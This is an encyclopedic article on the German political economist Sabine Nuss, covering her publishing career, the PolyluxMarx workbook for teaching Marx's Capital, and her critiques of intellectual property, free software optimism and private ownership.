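# Sabine Nuss: political economist, author and publisher

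## Career in research, publishing and Marx education

Sabine Nuss is a German political scientist, author and publisher who writes about property, digital goods and automation. She starts from Karl Marx's critique of political economy, his analysis of capitalism and of the economic theories that treat it as natural. Marx set out this critique mainly in the three volumes of *Capital*, the first of which appeared in 1867. Nuss has edited a journal of critical social science, headed the political communication department of a foundation, and served as managing director of Karl Dietz Verlag Berlin, which publishes the works of Marx and Friedrich Engels in German. She has also taught *Capital* to beginners for years, explaining the terms she relies on in her own books.

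### From PROKLA to the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation

In an early essay on the internet, *Download ist Diebstahl?* ("Is downloading theft?"), Nuss (2002) argued that the World Wide Web had revived an old dispute about what property is for. The essay appeared in PROKLA, a journal of critical social science whose name abbreviates *Probleme des Klassenkampfs* ("problems of class struggle"). Nuss also became one of the journal's editors. Her doctoral book, *Copyright & Copyriot*, examined the same conflict over intellectual property. The weekly Jungle World recommended the book to readers who could not explain how free software differs from open source.

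Her next employer, the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation (Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung), is the political foundation close to the German party Die Linke. Each of the larger German parties has such a foundation, which uses mostly public money for political education, research and scholarships. An undated author note, Eurozine's *Sabine Nuss*, lists her as both editor of PROKLA and head of the foundation's department for political communication. The note accompanies her essay *Contested copyright*, which looks back on the 2012 protests against ACTA, a planned treaty on enforcing intellectual property, so she probably held both posts in 2012 or soon after.

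Nuss most likely became managing director of Karl Dietz Verlag between 2017 and 2022. The publisher's autumn catalogue, *Herbst 2026 Verlagsprogramm* (Dietz Berlin, 2026), lists the historian Jörn Schütrumpf as managing director until 2017, and a 2022 author note gives Nuss that title. She may not have run the house alone, since Dietz Berlin (2020) introduced the historian Gerd-Rüdiger Stephan as co-managing director. It is unclear whether she still holds the post. Martin Beck, the *Verlagsleiter* (head of publishing), signs the 2026 catalogue, where Nuss appears as co-editor of an older title.

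### Karl Dietz Verlag Berlin

Germany has two publishers called Dietz, one in Berlin and one in Bonn, and people often confuse them. Both claimed the name of J.H.W. Dietz Nachf., a Social Democratic Party (SPD) publishing house that disappeared from the commercial register in 1934 after the Nazi state confiscated the party's property. Heidermann recounts what happened next in *Wiederauferstehung und Wiederaufstieg*, largely from the Bonn publisher's perspective.

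In April 1946 the SPD in the Soviet occupation zone merged with the Communist Party to form the Socialist Unity Party (SED), which later ruled East Germany. That June the SED's holding company and two individuals tried to re-establish the old publishing house. A Berlin court refused to register it, because company law allowed a firm to carry a personal name only if one of its founders had that name. The SED then found Karl Dietz, who managed a publishing house in the small town of Rudolstadt and had no connection with the old firm. In August 1947 he and Adolf Rupprecht, the last manager of the SPD's former business group, founded Dietz Verlag GmbH in Berlin. It became the SED's central party publisher and used the old firm's snake emblem until 1960. Heidermann thinks the new firm was meant to remind readers of the old one, and its use of the emblem strongly supports this view.

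The western SPD took much longer because its lawyers lacked the files they needed and the party was short of money. J.H.W. Dietz Nachf. returned to the register only in 1961. In 1973 a publisher belonging to the Friedrich Ebert Foundation, which is close to the SPD, bought the firm and moved it to Bonn. There the firm built a list around social democratic history, development policy and the foundation's own research.

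Dietz Berlin continued to publish Marx after 1990, but according to its *Herbst 2021 Verlagsprogramm* (2021), it spent the next two decades mainly on the history of the failed socialist experiments in Europe. It has since widened its list. Its central publication is the *Marx-Engels-Werke* (MEW), the blue volumes that German readers normally quote. The series began in 1956 and now has 44 volumes, with more than 1,700 writings and 4,170 letters. The Rosa Luxemburg Foundation has been responsible for editing it since 2006, so Nuss moved between two closely linked institutions. MEW is an affordable study edition, entirely in German. Scholars who want every draft in its original language use the separate *Marx-Engels-Gesamtausgabe* (MEGA), which began its present run in 1975 and is still unfinished.

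The difference matters for *Capital*, which fills MEW volumes 23 to 25. Marx finished only the first volume, and Engels assembled the other two from manuscripts written at different times. Even volume 23 is based on the fourth German edition of 1890, which Engels prepared. When the Rosa-Luxemburg-Stiftung presented a supplement with corrections and variants from the earlier editions, it explained that publishers had reprinted this text unchanged since 1962. Dietz Berlin began reprinting MEW volumes in paperback to keep the price down, and it plans to complete the series with a forty-fifth volume.

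Karl Dietz Verlag is a GmbH, a German limited company. The managing director of a GmbH represents it in law and runs the business, including contracts, budgets and staff, though the owners can give binding instructions. The role does not necessarily include choosing the books, and Beck introduces Dietz's seasonal lists, so the titles from these years show what kind of publisher Nuss helped to run but may not reflect her own choices. In autumn 2021 the house announced a new edition of C.L.R. James's *The Black Jacobins*, a history of the Haitian revolution. Dietz Berlin (2022) advertised David McNally's history of money, which ties money to the slave trade and the financing of wars, whereas the usual account ties it to peaceful barter.

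The title closest to Nuss's own interests is Amy Wendling's *Karl Marx über Technologie und Entfremdung* (on technology and alienation), announced for September 2021 and published in German in 2022. Wendling, a philosopher at Creighton University in Nebraska, places Marx between two views of work. In the older, humanist view, people are a different kind of force from nature, and labour is a meaningful activity through which they master it. In the newer view, which came from thermodynamics, people and nature are continuous, and labour is one more transfer of energy between bodies. Wendling argues that the newer view led Marx to look for human freedom increasingly in the abolition of labour and less in making labour meaningful.

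Dietz also published Nuss's own books on ownership and automation, including the co-edited *Marx und die Roboter* (Marx and the Robots), in a series called "Analysen". The series applies the ideas of Marx, Engels and Luxemburg to present-day conflicts, and its editors ask contributors to distinguish the ideas that are outdated from those that still hold.

### Reading *Capital* in a group

Nuss belonged to a group that first offered a course on *Capital* at the Free University of Berlin in 2003. Bruschi, Muzzupappa and colleagues (2012) recall in *PolyluxMarx* that they wanted to counter the disappearance of Marx from the university. In 2006 the group restarted the course at the Rosa Luxemburg Foundation, where more than forty people, most of them young, came to the first meeting. Twice as many came in 2008, during the financial crisis. By 2012 about a hundred people were signing up each year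 to work through the text in weekly meetings.

The slides grew out of those evenings. Participants kept asking the teachers to put them online, but slides alone leave out the argument that connects them, so the group spent two years writing a commentary. Valeria Bruschi, Antonella Muzzupappa, Sabine Nuss, Anne Steckner and Ingo Stützle wrote the book jointly, and it does not indicate which parts are Nuss's. The German edition of 2012 has 136 pages and 117 slides. An English edition, *PolyluxMarx: A Capital Workbook in Slides*, followed in 2013, and Stützle announced it on his blog in *We proudly present*. The Brazilian edition, *material de apoio à leitura d'o capital* (Bruschi, Muzzupappa and colleagues, 2016), was translated from the English and checked against the German. The bookseller Schweitzer describes a second German volume, *PolyluxMarx* (Bruschi, Muzzupappa and colleagues, 2015),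 as a condensed introduction for single evenings and weekend seminars, with games and a comic clip.

The first volume is for people who already know *Capital* and want to lead a group, though someone reading alone can use it alongside the original. Each page shows one slide with a commentary below it. Marx defines his terms in stages, so a word like "commodity" means more at the end of the book than at the start, and the authors use margin notes to show how far his argument has progressed. The first four chapters, which the authors consider the hardest of all three volumes, get by far the most slides. One slide is devoted to the opening sentence of *Capital*. Somebody reads the sentence aloud, others put it in their own words, and the questions nobody can answer yet go on a list that stays in view from session to session.

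Much of the advice concerns running the group. A group normally loses 20 to 30 per cent of its members after three or four meetings, but if half leave at once, the leaders should look at the atmosphere. Bruschi and colleagues advise leaders to slow down the people who talk most, who they say are more often men, and to put up with a minute's silence after a question. They also acknowledge that PowerPoint, which they use, simplifies the material, tempts leaders to lecture, and makes an interpretation look like a definition.

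They read *Capital* as an account of capitalism in its "ideal average", meaning the features it has in every country and period, and they acknowledge that others read it as a history of capitalism or a portrait of nineteenth-century England. They also start from structures, whereas standard economics starts from individual motives. For example, they argue that managers' greed did not cause the financial crisis, and that the greed itself has to be explained by the way financial capital works. Nuss also argues this way in her writing on property and machines.

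### From the commodity to surplus value

Marx begins with the **commodity**, a good or service that people produce for sale. It has a use value, which is whatever it is good for, and an exchange value, which is what its owner can get for it. The workbook compares two sacks of wheat, one that a serf hands over to a lord and one that a capitalist farm grows for the market. The wheat may look and taste the same, but only the second sack is a commodity, because of the social arrangement under which people grew it.

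Suppose two pairs of trousers exchange for one chair. Cloth and wood have nothing in common that would fix this ratio, so Marx looks for something both products contain and settles on labour. He measures it by the time the job takes at the normal level of technique and skill, which he calls socially necessary labour time. If he counted the hours each tailor actually spent, slow tailors would make the most valuable trousers. Producers find out what counts as normal only when they bring their goods to market.

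Course participants object at this point that people also buy and sell water and unworked land, not only products of labour, and that Marx seems to assume his theory of value where he ought to prove it. The recorded reply is that Marx first examines the products of labour as the normal case and comes to land in the third volume, and that he did not set out to prove the theory. On this account, every society has to divide up its work somehow, and a society of exchange does so through value. This clarifies what the theory is for, but it will not persuade an economist who explains prices by scarcity and demand, and the later steps all depend on the theory.

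Marxists disagree about where value arises. Some hold that it is already in the product when it leaves the workshop, which Nuss and her co-authors compare to the jam in a doughnut. The school known as the New Marx Reading holds that value exists only in the relation between commodities in exchange. Nuss and her co-authors present both views and say that the question stays open at this stage, but they later tell course leaders in a note that value does not exist without exchange, which is closer to the second view.

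**Productive force** (*Produktivkraft*) is Marx's term for the capacity of labour to produce, which depends on skill, organisation, science and machinery. When it rises, an hour of work yields more goods. If a new machine doubles the number of trousers that tailors normally make in an hour, each pair takes half as much of their labour as before, and to that extent its value falls.

Someone who sells a coat to buy bread ends up with a different useful thing, but someone who buys in order to sell starts and ends with money, which makes sense only if the second sum is larger. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M is money, C is a commodity and M′ is the larger sum. He calls this use of money and labour to make more money **valorisation**, and takes it to be the purpose of capitalist production, with meeting people's needs a means to that end. The process has no natural stopping point, since M′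 can always serve as the next M. Participants often object that real capitalists do not always want more. The workbook's answer is that competition forces them to behave as if they did.

Marx still has to explain the larger sum. If commodities exchange at their values, trade alone cannot create extra value, and cheating only moves value from one person to another. Marx therefore looks for a commodity that creates value when its buyer uses it, and finds it in labour-power, the capacity to work. Its value equals the value of the goods workers need to live and to raise the next generation. What counts as necessary depends on time, place and political strength, and the authors suggest asking a group whether a laptop now does. They also note that feminists have criticised Marx's treatment of unpaid housework, without which there would be no labour-power to sell.

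**Surplus value** is the value that workers add beyond the value of their wages, and which the employer keeps. A worker adds eight hours of value to a product in one day and receives a wage equivalent to five. The employer keeps three:

8 hours added = 5 hours in wages + 3 hours of surplus value

The rate of surplus value is the employer's part of the working day divided by the worker's, here 3 ÷ 5, or 60 per cent. Materials and machines do not change this rate because, in Marx's theory, they only transfer value they already have, and only living labour, the work people are doing now, adds new value. If the day's work uses up materials and machinery worth two hours of labour, the product is worth ten hours, the employer has paid the equivalent of seven, and the surplus is still three. The division of the day is analytical, since the worker does not actually stop after five hours and then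 start working for the employer.

Marx calls this exploitation, but according to the workbook he does not mean it as a moral charge. The worker has sold labour-power at its full value, and the employer has used what the contract provides. Low pay and bad conditions are not part of this definition, so a well-paid programmer counts as exploited too. The workbook also notes that Marx's angry chapter on the working day has led to many debates about whether he really kept moral judgement out of it.

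An employer can raise the surplus in two ways. The first is to lengthen the day to nine hours at the same wage, which raises the surplus from three hours to four and the rate to 80 per cent. Marx calls this absolute surplus value. The second is to keep the day at eight hours while the goods workers live on become cheaper, so that the wage represents four hours of labour instead of five. The surplus is again four hours, but the rate is 100 per cent. Marx calls this relative surplus value, and it depends on rising productivity. Workers may still be able to buy as much as before.

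A manufacturer brings in a better machine to produce below the normal cost and keep the difference. This advantage lasts until competitors install the same machine and prices fall across the trade. If the product is food, or equipment for making food, the value of labour-power falls as well. Employers who had nothing to do with the machine then gain from it, though no single employer planned this outcome.

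In Marx's theory, only workers create new value, yet employers replace them with machines when a machine costs less than the wages it saves. Bruschi and colleagues leave this contradiction to the third volume of *Capital*. They report that the chapter on machinery regularly leads participants to ask whether a fully automated economy would produce any value.

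## Intellectual property in informational capitalism

In *Download ist Diebstahl?*, Nuss starts from the problem that a commodity's owner has to sell it to collect the surplus value in it, and a song that anyone can copy for almost nothing may never find a buyer. People had copied music cassettes for years, but users can pass on a digital file millions of times without losing quality. Her 2006 book, *Copyright & Copyriot*, sets the conflict over **intellectual property** in **informational capitalism**, in which producing, controlling and selling information has become central. Intellectual property means the legal rights over intangible works and inventions, such as copyright and patents.

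Sellers tried to use technology to stop copying. IBM developed a system that let the rights holder decide how many copies a buyer could make and whether the buyer could burn the file to a CD. Some audio CDs carried useless data to stop computers from reading them, but some ordinary CD players could not play them either. Such protection may never be complete, because the data must be decrypted when someone listens to them. The law therefore punishes people who bypass it, under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in the United States and a 2001 directive in Europe.

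The industry also tried to change how people think about copying. The chairman of the international record industry federation claimed that music piracy feeds the drug trade, and one German author wanted the public to learn that people who copy illegally are thieves. This had little effect on users. The file-sharing service Napster had 200,000 users when the music industry sued it in December 1999, and later 20 million. After Napster closed in summer 2001, its users moved to other services.

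### The case for copyright

Record companies and software firms point out that they pay for development, advances and marketing long before they sell anything. They say they will invest only if the law protects their sales, and that their investment brings growth and jobs. The EU justified its directive in much the same way. Nuss finds gaps in this argument, since a legal right to sell a product does not mean anyone will buy it, and the link between growth and employment is highly controversial. But she is more interested in the theory behind the argument.

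**Property rights theory** holds that secure property rights make economies efficient. Nuss treats the American economist Douglass North, who won the Nobel prize in 1993, as its main representative. North adopted the standard economic assumptions that people try to maximise their own benefit and that goods are scarce because wants have no limit. He added transaction costs, the costs of measuring goods and of defining, protecting and enforcing rights to them. For example, a buyer has to find out what a product is like, and each side needs some assurance that the other will keep the contract.

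These costs rise as trade becomes more complex and anonymous. A state can lower them by securing property and setting common standards. In North's account, exclusive rights that bring owners a return also give them a direct incentive to produce more. An employer who cannot watch every worker may therefore gain by giving workers some rights over their own work. People might still cheat, so North's theory also requires an ideology that makes them regard the exchange as fair. The record industry's campaign against "theft" closely fits this part of the theory.

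Economists extend the argument to knowledge, which many people can use at once and which is hard to withhold from anyone. Giving it away would be best in the short run. But imitation costs less than invention, so in the long run nobody would have a reason to invent. Patents are meant to settle this conflict. This is probably the best economic argument for intellectual property. Nuss does not deny the facts behind it, and notes in *Contested copyright* that a program that may have taken years to develop can be copied in seconds.

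North asks what property rights do and drops the older question of how anyone came to own anything. The English philosopher John Locke had answered that question in the late seventeenth century. In his account, God gave the earth to everyone in common, but a person who picks a fruit mixes labour with it and so makes it private property. Locke thus made private property a natural right, which earlier writers had treated as a human convention. Nuss observes that Locke also counts the turf his servant cuts as his own, and so takes the master's power over the servant for granted.

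Her main reply to Locke comes from Marx, who argues that employers acquire property through their workers' unpaid labour. This is hard to see in exchange, because people in a shop obtain goods only by giving something of equal value, so everyone seems to have earned what they bring. Suppose an employer keeps three hours of value from each working day and pays a wage worth five. After five days the surplus is fifteen hours, enough for three more days' wages if we leave materials aside. The workers' past unpaid labour then pays for labour that will yield another surplus. Marx concludes that capitalism separates ownership from work, and that force, not labour, created the first capitalist property. The first conclusion depends on his theory of surplus value, but the points about force and Locke's servant do not.

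### Nuss's objections to North

Nuss first accuses North of projecting modern ownership onto all of history. North defines a property right as the right to exclude others, but medieval law mostly governed who could use a piece of land and for what. A historian therefore cannot simply rank the Middle Ages as a time of less secure property in North's sense, though one could still compare how safely medieval peasants kept their harvest.

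She also objects to his idea of efficiency. North calls an economy efficient when people's pursuit of their own benefit raises output. For Nuss, efficiency relates a means to a purpose, and in capitalist production output is only a means to valorisation. Firms leave capacity idle when more output would bring no profit. North could answer that output may grow even if nobody aims at it, and that he only needs a measure for comparing economies. But then his measure does not show whether production meets people's needs, which is what most people would hope for from an efficient economy.

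Nuss's most serious charge is that North's argument is circular. In her summary, secure property rights are efficient because private property under capitalism is efficient, and North has merely projected his own surroundings onto history. Judged by the definitions she quotes, this goes too far. North claims that countries with secure property rights perform better than countries without them. This is not a tautology, because security of ownership and growth of output are different things, and a country where output rose for decades although its rulers seized property at will could refute the claim. Nuss herself makes the argument circular by replacing North's output with valorisation, which in Marx's theory already presupposes private ownership of the means of production.

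The charge is stronger against the way North compares countries. According to Nuss, he uses "secure" and "efficient" property rights interchangeably. If he recognises efficient rights by the growth that followed, he cannot use them to explain that growth. In her example of Africa and Britain, North attributes Africa's weaker economic performance to missing values and credits the industrial countries with hard work, decency and honesty. Unless he has measured these values separately from wealth, the comparison shows only that Britain is richer. He also looks each time for what the poor country lacks, and so hardly considers conquest and forced labour. However, Nuss criticises his method without working through his individual cases, so she shows only that his comparisons could be circular.

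Her later work also counts against the charge, because it treats the incentive theory as a claim that could be false. In an article for the journal FIfF-Kommunikation (2008), she argues that open source contradicts the theory, because thousands of programmers develop software together, often unpaid.

The refutation applies only to the claim that people produce nothing unless they own the result. Nuss also writes that free software arose mostly in rich countries, among people who had the time and could afford computers, and that anyone who wants to earn money from creative work must try to turn it into a commodity. Ownership may therefore still increase how much people write or compose, at least while they need an income. She calls this dependence on wages a system of compulsion, and blames it on most people owning no means of production.

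### Copyleft and the argument from abundance

**Copyleft** is licensing that lets anyone use, change and pass on a work, provided later versions stay equally free. The American programmer Richard Stallman coined the term, founded the Free Software Foundation and wrote the General Public License (GPL), which keeps a program's human-readable source code open to everyone. Some developers found Stallman too political and preferred the term "open source", which sounded less communist to businesses. Dobusch (2008) calls copyleft an application of copyright that in a sense turns against itself, since authors use their rights to stop others from restricting the work.

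Stallman hoped that free software would lead to a freer society. The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig saw the internet as evidence against the belief that perfect property means perfect progress. Yochai Benkler, another legal scholar, argued that property hinders production when many people can produce information together. Other supporters called access to knowledge a human right, or warned that copy protection would let companies spy on users. Many of them also argued that digital goods are naturally abundant, so copyright makes them artificially scarce.

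Nuss replies that this argument leaves private property in everything else untouched. She says some things, such as fossil fuels, are scarce by nature, but most goods in a capitalist economy are scarce because their owners may exclude everyone who cannot pay. In *Contested copyright*, she gives the example of concert staff who search bags for drinks, and the harsher one of producers who destroy food to keep prices up while people starve. Activists who object to artificial scarcity only on the internet thus accept or overlook it in the supermarket.

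This claim is logically too strong. Saying that songs need no owner because they are abundant does not imply that bread needs one because it is scarce. The two also differ in that every extra loaf takes flour and labour, while an extra copy of a song takes almost no material or labour. But Nuss is right that the debate neglected private property in general, which she found hardly anyone on the copyleft side wanted to challenge.

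In *Kalkulierte Originalität*, the philosopher Kroeger (2011) sides with Nuss against Lessig and Stallman. He agrees with her that critics who treat intangible production as a special case never question property itself, and fail to see that property tends to expand into new areas. But he also thinks Lessig is very probably right that property suits intangible works badly. In his view, Lessig's point concerns whether these works should be property, whereas Nuss asks how they became property and what follows.

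The Marxist Ernst Lohoff argued in the same issue of FIfF-Kommunikation that digital goods are not commodities at all. In an exchange both sides give something up, but a company that sells a file still has it afterwards and can sell it a billion times without producing it again. He therefore denied that such goods have value in Marx's sense. Nuss, by contrast, holds that a product's physical nature does not decide its economic form. She considers the licence, under which the owner sells the right to use a work but keeps the work itself, the suitable way to trade in knowledge. Her account more easily explains how software companies make their profits, but she largely leaves aside the question of how much labour the millionth copy represents, which Lohoff's account raises.

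The alternatives to copyright proposed around 2001 support her reading. Some proposals had users donate to musicians, or used a levy on computers and recorders to finance a fund that paid artists according to their downloads. Business writers recommended giving software away to win customers and charging for upgrades. Both the activists, who wanted an open society, and the business writers, who wanted sales, expected someone to pay. If the product is free, the service or access becomes scarce instead. Nuss concludes that copyright and copyleft are rival ways of making digital goods fit for commodity exchange, and she leaves open which will win. She ends by saying that a free flow of data will not by itself call the old order of property and law into question.

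### VA Software and the sale of a way of working

*Copyright & Copyriot* applies this argument to individual companies. Schmidt (2007), reviewing the book for Jungle World in *Was hätte Marx gemacht?*, picks out VA Software as its most interesting case. A company like S.u.S.E., which distributed the free operating system Linux, left the program open and sold related services such as installation help and adaptation. VA Software sold programs that let people in different places develop software together over the internet, and helped companies recruit developers. After some trial and error, it began introducing the open-source way of working to other companies and so, in Nuss's words, was selling the production model itself.

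Free software had shown that large numbers of programmers can produce good code with flat hierarchies and open discussion. A company can raise productivity by letting its staff work together in the same way while keeping the code to itself. Schmidt reports that Nuss concluded that small changes are often enough to turn a community's free cooperation into production for the market, and that what programmers can do with their code depends on who employs them. A researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, can easily give it to the public, while a developer at a private company does not have that choice.

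She had noticed the beginnings of this in 2002, when a personnel manager at DaimlerChrysler Services was recommending a new model of work with phrases such as "having fun", "motivating volunteers" and "recognition for cool code". Nuss connected this model with the spread of temporary and freelance work, and with firms that set teams profit targets instead of giving them instructions. By 2008 she had another example, crowdsourcing, in which firms hand tasks to large numbers of volunteers. Some T-shirt companies had customers send in designs for free, discuss them and vote on them, and occasionally gave a cash prize for the best.

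In the book, Nuss also questions the word "free". Schmidt quotes her as saying that the movement means the freedom to do as one likes with one's own property, not freedom from having to work for capital. The movement's meaning fits a program's original author, who uses copyright to set the terms. It fits later users less well, because the GPL forbids them to close the code even if they have rewritten much of it.

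### The dispute with Oekonux

Richardson (2001), in *Interview with Stefan Merten, Nov 2001*, introduced Oekonux as a German mailing list on the revolutionary possibilities of free software. Its name combines *Oekonomie* (economy) and *Linux*. Merten, who founded the list, argued in a passage Smith quoted on Linux.com that most free software developers write it because they want to. He said they care first about the program's use because there is no profit to maximise, and he thought this made the software better. The organisers of the second Oekonux conference, whose website Straddle3 quoted in 2002, called free software a "germ form", an early form of a new way to produce what people need.

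Nuss and the Marx scholar Michael Heinrich answered in 2001 with a paper whose title translates as "Why free software can do capitalism no harm". In her own later texts, Nuss argues that a firm using free software gets a means of production for nothing, which under some conditions helps it increase relative surplus value. In *Open Source*, a short reference entry, she compares open code to public libraries, which never threatened capitalism either. Openness may hurt a single company, but it improves the general conditions of production. She concludes that open source disproves the incentive theory but is not the "germ" of a communist society.

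The two sides were closer than this suggests. In *Freie Software und Eigentum* (2009), Stefan Meretz, who wrote the Oekonux theses with Merten, classed free software as private or collective property under copyright, but as a commons and therefore not a commodity. Nuss could accept most of this, since she was looking at the business that grows up around the free program. The two sides disagreed mainly over whether such production would spread until it replaced the market.

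So far events have supported Nuss's position. Schrape (2016), in *Open Source Projekte als Utopie*, cites a forecast that most technology-minded firms would be using open-source components that year, even in critical areas. The free software movement had hoped Linux would replace Windows on the desktop, but in 2015 Linux had under 2 per cent of that market and Windows had 91 per cent. Companies had adopted the software without any visible move away from capitalism. Oekonux could still say that fifteen years is a short time for a change of this size, but it would then need to say what would show that the germ was growing.

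### How much hope is left

Nuss does allow free software some subversive potential at the end of the book. She writes that it can illustrate a possible non-capitalist way of producing and that it opens the dominant idea of property to question. Schmidt finds this remnant of optimism forced after the rest of the book, and thinks the limits of programming as a practice call for a gloomier conclusion.

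Her position is consistent, because an example like free software can change what people think is possible even if companies profit from it. But Schmidt has a point about the example's limits. Free software shows that people cooperate without selling the result when they already have another income, not how a society would grow food or staff hospitals on the same principle.

Schmidt is more hopeful than Nuss about technology. Nuss assumes that technology is neither progressive nor backward in itself and that its use makes it one or the other. Schmidt objects that every technology also reflects the purpose people developed it for. The internet took shape in science, under special rules, and business had to adapt it afterwards, which may help explain why sellers found it so hard to control.

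In *Contested copyright*, which first appeared in German in December 2012, Nuss never argues that intellectual property is better than the alternatives. The essay might seem to mark a retreat because the summary above the English version says that a property approach to intellectual goods "remains the lesser of many evils", but the phrase does not occur in the essay itself and the summary is most likely an editor's. It may be based on a passage in which Nuss says that people who want information to flow freely have no option but to strengthen the rights of creators. She means their position against publishers, who in her view should have to negotiate binding rates of pay. She also considers a general charge on broadband connections that would make downloading legal, but doubts that it would give every creator a fair income and expects consumers to bear the cost.

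She instead concludes by calling for more self-organised projects in which producers and consumers cooperate outside the market, and she does not want anyone to look for a business model in them. This agrees with the book, and she cites its section on the "dogma" that digital goods are not scarce. But she is more insistent here, calling it "imperative" to extend such spaces, whereas in the book she wrote that free software could illustrate another way of producing.

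The essay also gives the technology a larger role. In 2002 she had argued that free copies disturb only the sale of goods and leave capitalist production as it was. Ten years later she writes that computers and networks have given countless people means of production, so that they can now make music or software outside the valorisation of capital. But she does not think one sector can break away on its own, since musicians who give their songs away still have to pay at the supermarket. She therefore argues that people must also fight out the conflicts over the internet in the material world.

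## Private property and common ownership

Nuss had criticised copyright activists for objecting to private ownership only on the internet. In 2019 she published a book about ownership in general, *Keine Enteignung ist auch keine Lösung* ("Not expropriating is no solution either"), whose subtitle refers to the "great reappropriation" and the "poisoned promise" of private property. Her 2024 book, *Wessen Freiheit, welche Gleichheit?* ("Whose freedom, which equality?"), has sections with both of those names, so she probably reworked the earlier book, but its last three chapters are about socialisation. The magazine agora42 reprinted one section of the newer book in late 2024. Karl Dietz Verlag published both books. Nuss had become its managing director in 2017, according to an author note in LuXemburg's *Besitz ergreifen* (2022). By the time of the reprint she had left and was working as a freelance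 writer.

Between the two books, Nuss set out her argument in several essays. One grew out of a summer 2021 tweet in which she wrote that abolishing private property meant giving something to everyone, not taking something away. Overnight, the German word for private property became the country's top trending hashtag, and strangers demanded her car, her wallet and her bank details. She replied in *LuXemburg* with "Meins!" ("Mine!"), whose English version is titled *Expropriation Means Giving Everyone a Slice of the Pie*.

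### The apple and the ladder

Private property, in Nuss's use, is a social relation in which an owner may exclude everyone else from a thing, above all from the means of production. In LuXemburg, she separates personal property, such as an apple, from the means of producing it with the example of two people under an apple tree. Only one has a ladder, and the other will go hungry unless the owner agrees to share it. She does not want to take away personal belongings such as toothbrushes or refrigerators. Far fewer people own productive property than personal belongings. In *Kein Recht auf Rendite, aber ein Grundrecht auf Wohnen* (2019), an essay on housing, she cites a Bundesbank survey in which only ten per cent of German households had any business assets.

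She also distinguishes possession from ownership. People possess a thing if they control it, and own it if they have the legal right to decide what happens to it. A tenant possesses a flat that belongs to the landlord. Nuss says workers likewise possess the machines they use every day, while the owner decides what the machines are used for. Under German law, workers would not count as possessors because employees hold tools on the employer's behalf, but this rather supports her point that they have no say.

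Nuss gives the example of a bicycle factory where Peter builds five bicycles, Caroline owns all five, and she pays him less than they are worth. This alone doesn't prove exploitation, because Caroline also has to buy steel and tyres, so she would have to pay Peter less than the value of the bicycles even if she kept nothing for herself. Nuss needs Marx's theory of surplus value to show that part of the difference is Peter's unpaid labour. But even without that theory, Peter's work creates property for Caroline, and she decides what he builds.

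### How modern ownership arose

Under feudalism several people had rights to the same field. Peasants lived on it and farmed it because they belonged to a particular family, while the lord and the church took part of the harvest and often demanded labour. In *Gemeinschaft und ihr Eigentum* ("Community and its property", 2021), Nuss describes this as exploitation combined with rudimentary care for the people on the land. No single owner could shut everyone else out. The German Civil Code now lets owners do this, within the limits of the law and other people's rights, so houses can stand empty while people sleep on the street.

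In her essay for Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte's *Eigentum* (2020), Nuss takes a more distant comparison from the legal historian Uwe Wesel. Among the inhabitants of the far north in the early twentieth century, someone who did not need a thing had to lend it to anyone who asked. If the borrower broke or lost it, the lender had no claim to a replacement.

In Nuss's account, modern private property arose through dispossession. Over several centuries country people lost their land, often by force, in what historians call the enclosures. Many became beggars or vagrants and later went into the factories, partly to escape persecution by the authorities. Marx called such workers doubly free because they were legally free to sell their labour-power and also free of any means of production, which meant they had to sell it.

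Nuss thinks workers' legal freedom and equality are real and that capitalism depends on them, because workers can only sell their labour-power if it is theirs to sell. Employer and worker then sign a contract as equals, which hides the fact that the worker can hardly refuse. The legal scholar Foroud Shirvani, writing in the same issue of Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte, defends property because it gives people the independence to run their own lives. Nuss could accept this and still ask why most people own no means of production.

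Shirvani also places the Civil Code's idea of ownership in the tradition of Roman law, whereas Nuss calls exclusive ownership a phenomenon of the modern era. Lawyers had the idea long before capitalism, which weakens her claim. It is more convincing as a claim about how widely exclusive ownership applied, since only in modern times did it come to govern most land and most of what people produce.

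### The poisoned promise

Nuss accepts much of the claim by defenders of private property that it makes everyone richer. In 2021 she wrote that capitalist production has multiplied output and reduced poverty in large parts of the world. She objects that firms produce in order to expand their capital endlessly, so it makes no difference whether they make toxins, rubbish or musical lighters. She also argues that private owners take most of the gains, so bitter poverty persists despite enormous productive capacity.

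In the section that agora42 reprinted, Nuss calls the damage to soil, air and climate the biggest problem. She takes up the economist Elmar Altvater's proposal to call the present age the "Capitalocene", after capital, instead of the Anthropocene, after humanity. The people who suffer most from the damage flee to the rich industrial countries that caused most of it, and those countries close their borders. Nuss thinks it is no accident that this conflict has become acute in the age of private property.

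The timing alone proves little. In the opposing essay in Aus Politik und Zeitgeschichte, Heike Göbel, an economic policy editor at the Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung, recalls that East Germany's state-owned firms were run-down, inefficient and harmful to the environment. She also quotes the economist Lars Feld, who blames many environmental problems on too little private property, since people take better care of what they own. Nuss can answer Feld with Elinor Ostrom's field research, which she cites for the finding that communities can protect shared resources without either market or state. East Germany is harder for her to answer because the damage continued there without private owners. Her argument therefore depends heavily on what she proposes instead of private ownership.

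### A change of owner and a change of purpose

**Socialisation** (*Vergesellschaftung*) means bringing firms, housing or other resources under common ownership and democratic control. Nuss considers democratic control more important than legal ownership. When a city expropriates a landlord, she writes, at first only the name of the legal owner changes, and everything depends on what the city then does with the flats. Municipal and church landlords can also raise rents for profit. The editors of the LuXemburg issue cite the railway company Deutsche Bahn, which is entirely state-owned but behaves much like any other firm in the market.

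She does not expect the state to change this by itself, because it depends on taxes from a growing capitalist economy. Her models are cooperatives and non-profit firms. In the economy she wants, staff would decide together on their firm's purpose, firms would coordinate openly with one another, and the wider public would have a say.

This is roughly what she means by the great reappropriation, which appears in the 2024 book's chapter on "directly cooperative" socialisation. The "small reappropriation" comes in the next chapter, on Article 15 of the constitution, under the heading "learning by doing". It most likely means taking one area, such as housing, out of the market while the rest of the economy stays as it is. This would give people practice in the self-government that the great reappropriation requires. Nuss also wrote the foreword to Pfaff's *Vergesellschaftung und die sozialökologische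 Frage* (2024), a collection on socialisation and the ecological crisis. She calls socialisation a new paradigm in the foreword's title.

She says little in these essays about common ownership of data or platforms. She mentions digital goods only in a 2021 footnote, where she repeats her earlier point about artificial scarcity.

### Article 15 and the Berlin campaign

Article 14 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, guarantees property but requires owners to use it for the common good as well. It also lets the state expropriate people for the public benefit, with compensation. Such expropriations are routine, and about 200 cases were under way for planned roads when Nuss wrote her housing essay in 2019.

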